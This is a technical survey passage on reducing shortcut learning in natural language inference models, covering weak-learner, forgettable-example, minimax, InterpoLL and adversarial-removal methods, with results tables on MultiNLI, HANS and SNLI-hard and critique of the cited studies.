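Researchers could build a bias-only model for word overlap only because someone had already noticed that overlap predicts entailment. In a new dataset, the shortcuts may still be unknown. Several methods therefore use a model with little training or few parameters to find the examples that shortcuts affect. They assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than inference, so such a model will mostly learn shortcuts. An example that it confidently gets right probably contains a shortcut, and one that it confidently gets wrong probably contradicts one. AFLite doesn't need a named shortcut either, but it deletes the predictable examples, while these methods keep them.

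Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used an artificial cue to test the assumption that models learn shortcuts early in training. They added a number code to the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs, and in 60% to 90% of those pairs the code indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on test pairs with the right code and close to 0% on test pairs with a wrong one. A one-token code is about as easy to learn as a cue can be, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn every real shortcut this early.

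### Training on 2,000 examples

To get a shortcut-reliant model, Utama and colleagues trained a second BERT for three passes over 2,000 random MultiNLI pairs, which made it confident in its answers. They then used its probabilities on the rest of the training data in place of those of a bias-only model. Saving a copy of BERT early in its training would have been simpler, but that copy gave most of its answers a probability of only about 0.4, so it could not separate the examples clearly.

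A model like this picks up several cues at once, so it reduces the influence of many more examples. To limit the loss of useful training data, the researchers gradually weakened its probabilities p_b as the main model trained, replacing them with

p_b(k)^α / Σⱼ p_b(j)^α,

where α falls steadily from 1 to 0.8. By the end, probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) have become about (0.83, 0.08, 0.08). This is called annealing. The table gives averages over five runs.

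| Training of BERT-base | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| Reweighting with annealing | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| Product of experts with annealing | 81.9% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% |

The same three methods had reached 68% to 69% on HANS with a bias-only model designed for overlap, so not knowing the shortcut did little to reduce accuracy there. It reduced accuracy more on MultiNLI itself, where the product of experts lost almost four points.

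That loss occurs partly because the shallow model had learned more than one shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models and split MultiNLI's development data by whether a simple overlap model got each pair right. The shallow models scored 79% to 85% on the pairs the overlap model got right and 56% to 59% on the pairs it got wrong, where guessing would score about 33%. They must have used other cues or some real inference on the second group, and the main model loses part of that too.

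Targeting several cues at once may also work better than targeting one. Confidence regularisation with the shallow model raised accuracy on four other inference datasets by an average of 1.1 points. With the overlap model, accuracy rose on two of them and fell slightly on the other two.

### A very small network

*Learning from others' mistakes* limits the size of the weak model instead of its training data. The weak model is a version of TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million, and it is trained on all of MultiNLI. It scored 67% on MultiNLI and got only 0.4% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right.

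The researchers manually sorted the 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with the most confidence. In 43% of them, it predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. The two best-known shortcuts therefore account for most of its confident errors, although five shared words is a loose criterion when premises are long. TinyBERT also tended to predict contradiction when the hypothesis contained a word like "dull" or "boring", but the researchers did not investigate this possible cue further.

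They then trained BERT-base in a product of experts with TinyBERT. In a second version, they added the ordinary loss at a weight of 0.3 to recover some in-distribution accuracy.

| Training of BERT-base (six runs) | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

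Average HANS accuracy rose from 62% to 69% and 68%. The product of experts alone gained 30 points on one half of HANS and lost 17 on the other, so some of the change was over-correction.

This gets much worse if the weak model is too strong. With a larger weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MultiNLI, which is below chance. The weak model already classified most training pairs correctly and confidently, so the main model learned mostly from the remaining pairs, where the usual cues suggest the wrong label.

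### Examples that a model forgets

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) call an example forgettable if a model gets it right after one pass over the data and wrong after a later one, or never gets it right. They tracked two simple networks for five passes. One averages the word vectors of each sentence (a bag of words), and the other is a small recurrent network. For the bag-of-words network, 63,390 of MultiNLI's 393,000 examples were forgettable.

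The usual cues are reversed among the forgettable examples. Entailed pairs in this subset have less word overlap than other pairs. Negation words such as "not" and "never" occur in 9.9% of its contradictions and 11.5% of its other pairs, compared with 31.5% and 10.4% in the full dataset.

The researchers' remedy, which needs no new loss function, was to train BERT for three passes on all of MultiNLI, then for three more at a smaller learning rate on the forgettable examples alone.

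| Examples used in the second stage | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgotten by BERT itself (17,748) | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Forgotten by the recurrent network (46,740) | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgotten by the bag-of-words network (63,390) | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Forgotten by a model designed for overlap (about 200,000) | 83.9% | 69.5% |

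The random control shows that the gain comes from the choice of examples, not longer training. But BERT may not have learned much new inference in the second stage. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already separate entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs if the probability threshold for predicting entailment was set very high. The second stage moved the best threshold to about 0.5, so part of the gain comes from correcting BERT's overconfidence in entailment.

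### Minimax training

All of these methods assume that the main model would use the same shortcuts as the weak one. Amirkhani and Pilehvar tested this assumption on two datasets, using limited-capacity models and hypothesis-only models. Both kinds failed to predict the main model's behaviour on a third to a half of the examples.

Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, avoid this mismatch by using the main model's own errors. A small auxiliary network g gives every training example a weight. The main model f adjusts its parameters θ to make the weighted loss small, while the auxiliary adjusts its parameters φ to make it large:

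min over θ, max over φ of Σᵢ g_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The researchers rescale the auxiliary's weights to average 1 in each batch, because otherwise it could increase the sum by giving every example the maximum weight. With rescaling, it can increase the sum only by putting more weight on examples with a high loss. The researchers then add 1 to each weight, which keeps easy examples in training. The auxiliary is a three-layer network whose input is averaged word vectors, so it has to learn which kinds of examples are hard and cannot look up each loss. The main model first trains normally for three passes, because its losses don't indicate shortcuts until it has learned some.

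BERT-base trained this way scored 83.6% on MultiNLI and 72.8% on HANS, compared with 84.4% and 62.6% after ordinary training. Its HANS score is two to five points above those of the three earlier methods, though Korakakis and Vlachos took those scores from the original papers rather than rerunning the methods. When they assigned the largest weights to the easiest examples instead, HANS accuracy fell to 59.6%, so the learned weights matter. When they removed the added 1, so that weights could fall to zero, accuracy dropped to 80.1% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on HANS, so the model evidently still learns something from easy examples.

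### InterpoLL

Reweighting an example does not change its content. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) instead dilute the shortcut inside the model's representation of each example. Their method, InterpoLL, has five steps.

1. Train TinyBERT on the dataset in the ordinary way. Call the examples it gets wrong "minority" examples and the rest "majority" examples.
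2. In each batch, use the main model's encoder to turn every example x into a vector f(x).
3. For each majority example xᵢ, pick a random minority example xⱼ with the same label, and a random number λ between 0 and 0.5. Replace the vector of xᵢ with z = (1 − λ) · f(xᵢ) + λ · f(xⱼ).
4. Leave the vectors of minority examples unchanged.
5. Predict the labels from these vectors and update the whole model with the ordinary loss. The label of xᵢ stays the same, because both examples share it.

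Suppose, as a great simplification, that the first number in a vector represents word overlap and the second represents whether the premise supports the hypothesis. An entailed pair with high overlap might be (1, 1) and one with low overlap (0, 1). Mixing them with λ = 0.4 gives (0.6, 1). The support signal keeps its full strength because both pairs share it, while the overlap signal weakens, so the model gains less from relying on overlap.

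Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with nine other methods on BERT-base, with five runs of each. Some of these can be used only if someone has identified which examples go against the shortcut, or has built a bias-only model for it. GroupDRO minimises the loss on whichever known group of examples currently has the highest loss. JTT ("just train twice") trains one model briefly and gives extra weight to its errors when training a second. DFR retrains only the last layer. Among the methods that don't require this information, CNC uses a contrastive loss and RNF is designed to neutralise the shortcut in the model's representations. "Weak learner" is the TinyBERT method.

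| Training of BERT-base | Needs prior knowledge, according to the paper | MultiNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| Product of experts | yes | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | yes | 84.7% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| JTT | yes | 84.1% | 71.8% | 62.8% |
| DFR | yes | 84.4% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
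| Minimax | no | 83.5% | 72.4% | 62.6% |
| Weak learner | no | 83.8% | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| CNC | no | 83.1% | 72.4% | 62.7% |
| RNF | no | 83.6% | 69.9% | 62.2% |
| InterpoLL | no | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |

InterpoLL leads the next best method by about three points on both HANS and the stress tests, and the other methods barely changed the stress test results. The comparison looks fair to the older methods, since most score at least as well as in their own papers. InterpoLL also raised HANS accuracy for larger models, for example from 74.7% to 80.1% for RoBERTa-large. Training took five hours instead of four. But the paper doesn't report accuracy on the two halves of HANS separately. An average of 75.6% means that accuracy on the non-entailed half must be above 51%, which is a real gain, though accuracy on the entailed half may have fallen.

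Much of InterpoLL's improvement comes simply from mixing examples. Mixup, an older technique that blends random pairs of examples and their labels, scored 69.3% on HANS, achieving about half of InterpoLL's gain over ordinary training. Adding minority vectors to majority ones worked better than the reverse, and pairing examples with the same label worked better than pairing examples with different labels.

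The claim that InterpoLL also reduces the shortcut in the model's representations has weaker support. Korakakis and colleagues used a probe that gives a higher score the more easily it can extract a cue. For overlap, it gave 2.7 for InterpoLL and 2.9 for ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each, so the difference could be chance. Confidence regularisation scored 4.5. InterpoLL therefore seems to avoid making the shortcut easier to extract, but it doesn't remove it. (The figures for JTT and the product of experts are identical throughout this comparison, which suggests a copying error.)

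These methods change the loss or the model's internal vectors, which users of a commercial language model cannot do. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) instead applies the preference for minority examples to the selection of fine-tuning data, which these users can control.

### When the hard examples are wrong

Dataset cartography showed that the hardest examples contain many labelling errors, so methods that emphasise these examples may teach the model those errors. Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge this risk for minimax training.

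The published examples suggest that high weights can go to mislabelled or unclear pairs. Of the MultiNLI pairs in the table of examples, the two with the highest weights are both labelled neutral. One has the premise "Some people do I know" and the hypothesis "I do know some people", which most readers would call an entailment. The other pairs "Grace and consistency?" with "Consistency?", and neither question states anything. The low-weight examples in the table can't be used to judge the method because they look like sentences from HANS. Two of them also have the wrong label, including "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", which is marked as an entailment.

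Training only on hard examples also works badly. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT solely on the 17,748 examples that it forgets, it scored 49.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 74.7% for a random set of the same size. On HANS it scored 37.9%, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the examples, some of which may be hard because they are mislabeled. Training BERT on the full dataset first and then on the same examples raises its HANS score by six points.

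Korakakis and colleagues tested the problem directly by giving 5% of the training examples a wrong label.

| Training of BERT-base with 5% wrong labels | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| GroupDRO | 35.9% | 34.7% |
| JTT | 36.9% | 33.4% |
| Minimax | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| InterpoLL | 64.8% | 63.9% |

A plausible reason for InterpoLL to do better is that it gives wrong labels less influence. TinyBERT gets about a third of MultiNLI wrong, so if it also got nearly all the mislabelled examples wrong, these would make up roughly one in seven of the minority examples. Minimax training and JTT increase the influence of these wrong labels. InterpoLL gives the mislabelled examples no extra weight and instead mixes them, at an average strength of a quarter, into majority examples whose labels are mostly right.

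However, the size of the effect is hard to believe. Ordinary BERT lost 43 points on MultiNLI when 5% of the labels were wrong, and every method except InterpoLL did worse than guessing on HANS. Something other than the noise may have gone wrong in training, so the result is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

It is also unclear how well the weak models pick out the right examples. Korakakis and colleagues report that TinyBERT's errors include 95% of MultiNLI's true minority examples, but they don't report what share of its errors are minority examples. The 95% figure is hard to interpret without that share, because a model that got every example wrong would include all the minority examples in its errors. When BERT-large replaced TinyBERT, its errors included 94% of the minority examples. This is surprising because the same paper shows ordinary BERT reaching high accuracy on minority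 training examples by the end of training.

### Shortcuts that a weak model misses

If a cue is subtle or rare, a weak model may not learn it, and then its errors can't be used to detect the cue. Korakakis and colleagues address this problem with two experiments. In the first, they deleted all high-overlap entailments and all contradictions with a negated hypothesis from MultiNLI. Ordinary training on the rest gave 54.3% on HANS, and InterpoLL gave 71.9%. But deleting these pairs probably creates a new shortcut that is easy to learn, because high overlap now predicts non-entailment, as it did when He and colleagues removed predictable pairs. The experiment therefore does not test a shortcut that is hard to learn.

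In the second, they added a label name to each hypothesis, correct with probability p and random otherwise. When p was 0.6 or 0.8, InterpoLL scored about 73%, while ordinary training fell to 61% and 56%. Both methods scored about 80% when p was 0.2 and 75% when it was 0.4. These weaker cues still lowered both methods' scores by about 5 to 10 points compared with training on unaltered data, and InterpoLL recovered none of that loss. This contradicts Korakakis and colleagues' conclusion that InterpoLL remains effective for cues that models are less likely to learn early.

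A similar gap appears in real data for hypothesis cues. The product of experts with TinyBERT scored 76.5% on MultiNLI's hard subset, no better than the 77.0% of ordinary training, and adding the ordinary loss raised it only to 77.6%. Utama and colleagues had earlier gained three points on a hard subset of MultiNLI with a hypothesis-only model. Minimax training raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by 0.7 points. Using the examples forgotten by the bag-of-words network did not improve results on the hard subset, the stress tests or Adversarial NLI. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used the examples forgotten by a hypothesis-only network, accuracy on the hard subset rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. They conclude that a model designed for the specific cue works better for weaker cues like these. Methods for unknown shortcuts have thus succeeded mostly against word overlap.

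### Choosing the settings

Each method has settings that control how strongly it acts. Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor basis for choosing them, because ordinary training usually scores highest there. HANS would be a better basis, but anyone who tunes on HANS already knows about the overlap shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues raise this objection to selecting the examples with the highest final loss, since finding the best cut-off would require the out-of-distribution test set. Their own definition of a forgettable example has no cut-off.

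Utama and colleagues went furthest in avoiding the problem. They used only training data to choose how many examples to train the shallow model on and how many passes to make over them. The model had to get 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples right, and more than 90% of its predictions had to have a probability above 0.9. They fixed the final value of α at 0.8 for every task and accepted that this might not be the best choice. The two rules for the shallow model came from the experiment with the number code, so they may suit obvious cues better than subtle ones. The value of α also matters, since letting it fall to 0 in a test on question pairs returned performance to that of ordinary training.

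Other settings are harder to choose without knowing the shortcut. Minimax training scores lower on HANS if the main model's first stage is much shorter or longer than two or three passes. InterpoLL is less sensitive to the choice of weak model. It scored between 74.8% and 75.6% on HANS with six ways of finding the minority examples, including one without a separate model. But drawing λ from other ranges or distributions sharply reduced its accuracy. Korakakis and Vlachos note that the shortcuts in the datasets they used are already well known, and that their method still needs testing on datasets with other shortcuts.

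## Can adversarial training erase a shortcut from a model's representations?

Residual learning changes a model's answers, but the cue may remain in the vectors the model uses to compute them. Adversarial training is meant to remove the cue from those vectors. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the label from the model's hypothesis vector alone. The model's encoder, which turns sentences into vectors, learns to make the adversary fail. If no classifier could predict the label from the hypothesis vector, the model could not use a hypothesis-only shortcut.

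"Adversarial training" more commonly means altering a model's inputs, for example with typing errors or paraphrases, until the model makes a mistake, and then training it on the altered inputs. The method discussed here instead trains the model against a classifier.

### Gradient reversal

*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) adds an adversary to InferSent, a recurrent network that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, as vectors p and h. The main classifier receives both vectors, their difference and element-wise product, while the adversary receives only h.

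The adversary has to keep improving, because the failure of a poor classifier would prove nothing. At the same time, the encoder has to change h so that the adversary gets worse. A gradient reversal layer between the two makes it possible to train both at once. It passes h to the adversary unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient that reaches the encoder. The loss is

L = L_NLI + λ_Loss · L_Adv,

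where L_NLI is the main classifier's loss and L_Adv the adversary's. The weight λ_Loss sets how much the adversary's loss counts, and a second weight, λ_Enc, scales the reversed gradient. Each part of the model therefore follows a different gradient:

- main classifier: ∇L_NLI
- adversary: λ_Loss · ∇L_Adv
- hypothesis encoder: ∇L_NLI − λ_Loss · λ_Enc · ∇L_Adv

Suppose one number in h is high when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and the correct label is contradiction. Raising this number would reduce both classifiers' losses, so both derivatives are negative, say −0.2 for the main loss and −0.5 for the adversary's. Training moves against the derivative, so ordinary training would raise the number. With both weights set to 1, the encoder's derivative is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training lowers the number. With λ_Enc = 0.4, the two effects cancel out.

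### Swapping in random premises

Belinkov and colleagues also tried a version without a separate adversary. In a share λ_Rand of the training pairs, they replaced the premise with a random one from another pair and kept the label. The new premise says nothing about the old label, so a model that still predicts this label is probably using the hypothesis. The gradient into the hypothesis encoder is again reversed, which penalises the encoder for correct answers. No gradient reaches the premise encoder, because a random premise has nothing reliable to teach it. With L_Rand for the loss on the swapped pairs, the total is

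L = (1 − λ_Rand) · L_NLI + λ_Rand · L_Rand.

Swapping the premise can leave the old label correct. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral with its original premise and stays neutral with a new one about two dogs on a beach. Training then penalises the encoder for a correct answer. Belinkov and colleagues credit a reviewer with this objection and suggest swapping premises only in entailments and contradictions.

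### Predicting the premise

Both methods follow from one idea, which Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) set out in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. Instead of predicting the label from the two sentences, a model could predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. A cue in the hypothesis would be no substitute for reading the premise in this task, because the premise is what the model has to produce. By Bayes' rule,

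log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H).

The researchers treat the last term as a constant. What remains is the ordinary training objective minus a term that rewards predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. Estimating p(y | H) with a classifier that reads h gives the adversary. The alternative is to average the full model's predictions over random premises P′, which gives the swapped-premise method:

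p(y | H) = E[p(y | P′, H)].

That second derivation has a mistake. To avoid taking the logarithm of an average, the paper replaces −log E[p(y | P′, H)] with −E[log p(y | P′, H)] and states that the replacement is never larger. In fact, it is never smaller, by Jensen's inequality. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.1 with one premise and 0.9 with another, the original term is 0.69 and the replacement is 1.20. Training therefore raises an upper bound, which can increase without any improvement in the real objective. A near-zero probability for a few random premises is enough to make the bound very large. This may be one reason the swapped-premise method was unstable.

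Adversarial training can remove a shortcut from a toy dataset. Each premise is the letter a or b, and it entails the hypothesis only if both start with the same letter. In training, every entailed hypothesis also ends in c. An ordinary model learned to look for the c and scored 50% on test data without it. Adversarial training with strong enough weights raised this to 100%. The residual method of He and colleagues had failed on a cue that always predicted the label. Adversarial training doesn't need counterexamples here, because the encoder can drop the c and still fit the training data by comparing the first letters. In real sentences, a shortcut can rarely be separated so cleanly from the information the model needs.

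### Effects on other test sets

Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets, including SNLI-hard. Training with an adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, mostly by less than two points. Training with swapped premises improved accuracy on only five, but by 5 to 31 points. The table shows some of the results.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversary | Swapped premises |
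|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| SPR (semantic roles) | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| Add-One-RTE (added adjectives) | 66.2% | 66.2% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI matched | 45.9% | 47.2% | 43.8% |
| SNLI-hard | 68.0% | 66.3% | 55.6% |

The largest gains probably don't reflect better inference. The score of 56.8% on SICK is what a model would get by always guessing the most frequent label. The model that gained 17 points on Add-One-RTE lost almost 50 on SNLI, falling to about 35%, which is also the score for always giving the same answer. The researchers chose the weights separately for each test set, using labelled examples from it, so they could have selected a model because it strongly favoured the most common label in that set.

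The adversary's smaller gains fit the theory better. The gains should be largest on datasets whose cues differ from SNLI's, and a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI did worse than guessing the most frequent label on every dataset in this comparison except MultiNLI. The adversary helped most on SPR, whose cues are very different from SNLI's, and little on MultiNLI. Raising the weights to between 1.5 and 5 increased the gain on SICK to 11 points but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on SNLI and 4.2 on SNLI-hard.

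The results on SNLI-hard are the main evidence against the method. On the full test set, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% with the adversary and to 78.3% with swapped premises. The hard subset is about a third of the test set, so accuracy on the easy two thirds hardly changed with the adversary and fell by less than three points with swapped premises. Most of the loss was on the hard examples, whereas a model that had lost the cue should have got worse on the easy examples and better on the hard ones. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain cues. They also mention a reviewer's alternative explanation, that the hypothesis vectors had lost information in general. The reviewer's explanation fits this pattern better, since a model with poorer information about meaning would have to rely more on whatever cues were left.

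They also measured how often each model predicted contradiction for hypotheses with words like "sleeping" and "nobody". One setting of the swapped-premise method reduced this rate by between 43% and 88% for the ten words they tested, while a stronger setting increased it for seven. The baseline figures are puzzling, however, because ordinary InferSent reportedly predicted contradiction for only 24% of hypotheses with "sleeping", although 88% of them were contradictions. That would mean it misclassified most of these examples, which is hard to reconcile with its overall accuracy of 84%.

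In an independent test, the adversary gave slightly better results on hard examples. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the hypotheses for phrases that mostly occur with one label, such as "video games", which occurs with the contradiction label in 85% of cases. Their easy test examples contain only phrases that point to the right label, and their hard ones contain only phrases that point to the wrong label. They also tried reweighting the training examples. Examples without such phrases counted more for the main classifier and, when there was an adversary, examples with them counted more for the adversary.

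| Training of InferSent | SNLI | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Reweighting only | 84.1% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Adversary only | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Adversary and reweighting | 82.2% | 86.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with weights that change during training | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

The adversary alone gained one point on hard examples and lost almost five on easy ones. Reweighting alone gained more on hard examples and lost less on easy ones. The method in the last row raised the weights whenever the performance gap between easy and hard development examples was above a target, so it directly optimised the measure used to evaluate it. It also lost 19 points on easy examples, far more than it gained on hard ones.

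The adversary needs a vector that represents only the hypothesis. BERT and similar models process both sentences as one sequence, so they have no such vector. Liu and colleagues expected models that mix the two sentences to be harder to train this way and left them for later work. All the experiments with adversaries therefore use InferSent, which was already well behind BERT in accuracy.

### What a new classifier recovers

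The adversary's low accuracy shows only that the encoder can make that particular classifier fail while both are still changing. Belinkov and colleagues therefore tested for removal by freezing the encoder after training and training a new classifier on its hypothesis vectors.

The adversary predicted the label poorly during training, as intended, but the new classifier came close to the accuracy of an ordinary hypothesis-only model, which is about 69% on SNLI. The encoder had learned to prevent the adversary from predicting the label without removing the information. The researchers compare this to an experiment in which neural networks learned to encrypt messages that looked secure, but closer inspection showed that an eavesdropping network could still read them.

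Belinkov and colleagues also ran the test on an encoder with random weights. A classifier trained on its hypothesis vectors scored 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. The score was probably this high because the encoder builds its vectors from pretrained word vectors. Most hypothesis cues in SNLI are single words, and even random weights preserve a good deal of information about which words a sentence contains. Training did not update the word vectors, and Belinkov and colleagues suggest that later attempts should apply the adversary to the word vectors too.

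With swapped premises and strong weights, the new classifier did worse than it did on the random encoder, so the method removed some of the information. But accuracy on the inference task also fell. The hypothesis vectors therefore seem to have lost other information besides the cues.

### Twenty adversaries

A single adversary may be too easy to evade. If it is a linear classifier, it reads the label from h in one particular way, and the encoder can respond by moving the information somewhere else in the vector. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used up to 20 adversaries at once, each with its own random starting point. For n adversaries, the encoder and the main classifier minimise

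(1 − λ) · L_NLI − (λ/n) · Σᵢ L_Adv,i,

while each adversary minimises its own loss. Here λ sets the balance between the inference task and the adversaries.

Stacey and colleagues then froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and reported the highest accuracy among them. The table gives the results for vectors of different lengths.

| Adversaries in training | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
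|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Longer vectors have more room to encode the label, so removing it takes more adversaries. This helps explain the result of Belinkov and colleagues, who used one adversary with vectors of 2,048 numbers. Stacey and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with one adversary and ten times with five, and the difference between the two was statistically significant for every vector length except 256. A single adversary could also remove more of the signal if λ was 0.9 or higher, but accuracy on the inference task then fell sharply, which did not happen with 20 adversaries.

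However, a nonlinear classifier could still recover much of the information. On models trained with linear adversaries, it scored 66%, the same as a linear classifier scores on a model trained without any adversary. This was true both with ten adversaries and 2,048-dimensional vectors and with five adversaries and 512-dimensional vectors, where a linear classifier had scored only 44%. Training with nonlinear adversaries lowered the nonlinear classifier's score only to 62% and 60%.

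Stacey and colleagues say they conclusively show that a model with a linear classifier will not base its decisions on the shortcut, but their own figures don't support this. The lowest score in the table is 42% and the score for full-length vectors is 53%, while guessing would give 34%. A linear classifier could still use what remains of the shortcut.

The benefit on other data is also less clear than the averages suggest. Across 13 test sets, including SNLI and SNLI-hard, an ensemble of 20 adversaries raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, a single adversary by 1.6 and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts by 1.2. Most of the ensemble's advantage comes from two datasets, SPR and FN+ (a set built from paraphrases), where it gained 13.5 and 12.2 points. On the other 11, it gained an average of 0.6 points and the product of experts 0.5. On SNLI-hard, where the absence of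 the shortcut should matter most, the ensemble gained 1.7 points and the product of experts 4.2, but the product of experts lost 3.9 points on SNLI as a whole, while the ensemble lost none.

Even without debiasing, InferSent's scores differ widely between studies. Trained on SNLI, it scored 25.6% on SICK and 52.5% on SPR in Belinkov and colleagues' experiments, but 50.6% and 30.4% in Stacey and colleagues'. Differences this large between two versions of the same baseline make it hard to attribute gains on these datasets to removing a shortcut.

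### Generating the premise

Belinkov and colleagues had only approximated the task of predicting the premise, because the number of possible sentences is so large. Two years later, pretrained models that generate text made a direct attempt practical. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, trained BART, a model of this kind, to write the premise when given the hypothesis and a label. To classify a pair, they compute how probable the actual premise is under each of the three labels and choose the label with the highest value:

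p(y | P, H) ∝ p(P | y, H) · p(y | H), with p(y | H) set to 1/3.

Each label then has a probability of exactly one third, averaged over all the premises the model might generate for a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone cannot make any label more likely, whatever the training data.

| Training of BART | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI matched | Its hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8% | 81.0% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
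| Generating the premise | 70.8% | 73.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Generating, then fine-tuned to classify | 86.3% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 76.5% |

The gap between the ordinary and hard test sets disappears, but accuracy falls on both. A model that generates premises has to learn to predict every word, but when annotators of one dataset marked the words that explain the label, they marked on average under 21% of the words in the premise. Most of what the model learns to predict therefore doesn't affect the answer.

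Fine-tuning the model as a classifier recovers most of the loss. For this step, Asael and colleagues replaced the value of 1/3 with the predictions of a frozen hypothesis-only model, which makes the training a product of experts. They went back to 1/3 for testing. Some of the shortcut returned with fine-tuning, as the correlation between the model's answers and those of a hypothesis-only model rose from about zero to 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary classifier. Asael and colleagues state that the fine-tuned models match or surpass ordinary ones on the hard sets. This is true for SNLI, but on MultiNLI the fine-tuned model is still more than two points behind.

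The guarantee covers only the part of the input that the model conditions on. For word overlap, the researchers had to train another version, which received the words the two sentences share and generated the rest. It scored between 51% and 58% on the three parts of HANS, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute the low scores to the fact that the two sentences in a HANS pair share nearly all their words, unlike those in the training pairs, which left the model almost nothing to generate.

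### Probing residually trained models

Residual learning doesn't try to remove anything from the representations, but a model that has stopped using a cue might also stop encoding it. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this on BERT models trained with several forms of residual learning. Their probes predict whether the cue itself is present, whereas a retrained hypothesis-only classifier predicts the inference label. The overlap probe uses BERT's joint vector for a pair to predict whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The negation probe predicts whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negation words. Half of the examples have the cue.

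A probe's accuracy is a crude measure, because a probe with enough training data may eventually find even a faint signal. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression, which takes into account how quickly the probe learns. Imagine sending someone the correct yes-or-no answers for a list of vectors that they already have. Without a probe, each answer costs one bit. With a probe, the answers are sent in blocks. The first 2% cost one bit each, and both sides train a probe on them. For the next block, an answer to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing. Both sides then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. Compression is

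C = (bits needed without a probe) / (bits needed with it).

A compression of 1 means the probe learned nothing useful. A compression of 3.2 means about 3,100 bits were enough to encode 10,000 answers, and 4.9 means about 2,000 were enough. Compression is high only if the probe can easily learn to read the cue from few examples.

The table shows results for models trained on MultiNLI. The last column is accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that target lexical overlap, averaged over five runs.

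| BERT-base | Bias-only model | Compression, overlap | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | – | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, joint training | overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, joint training | overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT trained on few examples | 4.6 | 53.2% |
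| Debiased focal loss, joint training | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Ordinary training on MultiNLI already makes overlap much easier to extract from the model's representations than it was after pretraining. All eight debiased models tested did better on HANS than the ordinarily trained model and made overlap even easier to extract, with compression between 3.6 and 4.9. Compression also rose when γ, which sets the strength of the focal loss, was increased from 1 to 4.

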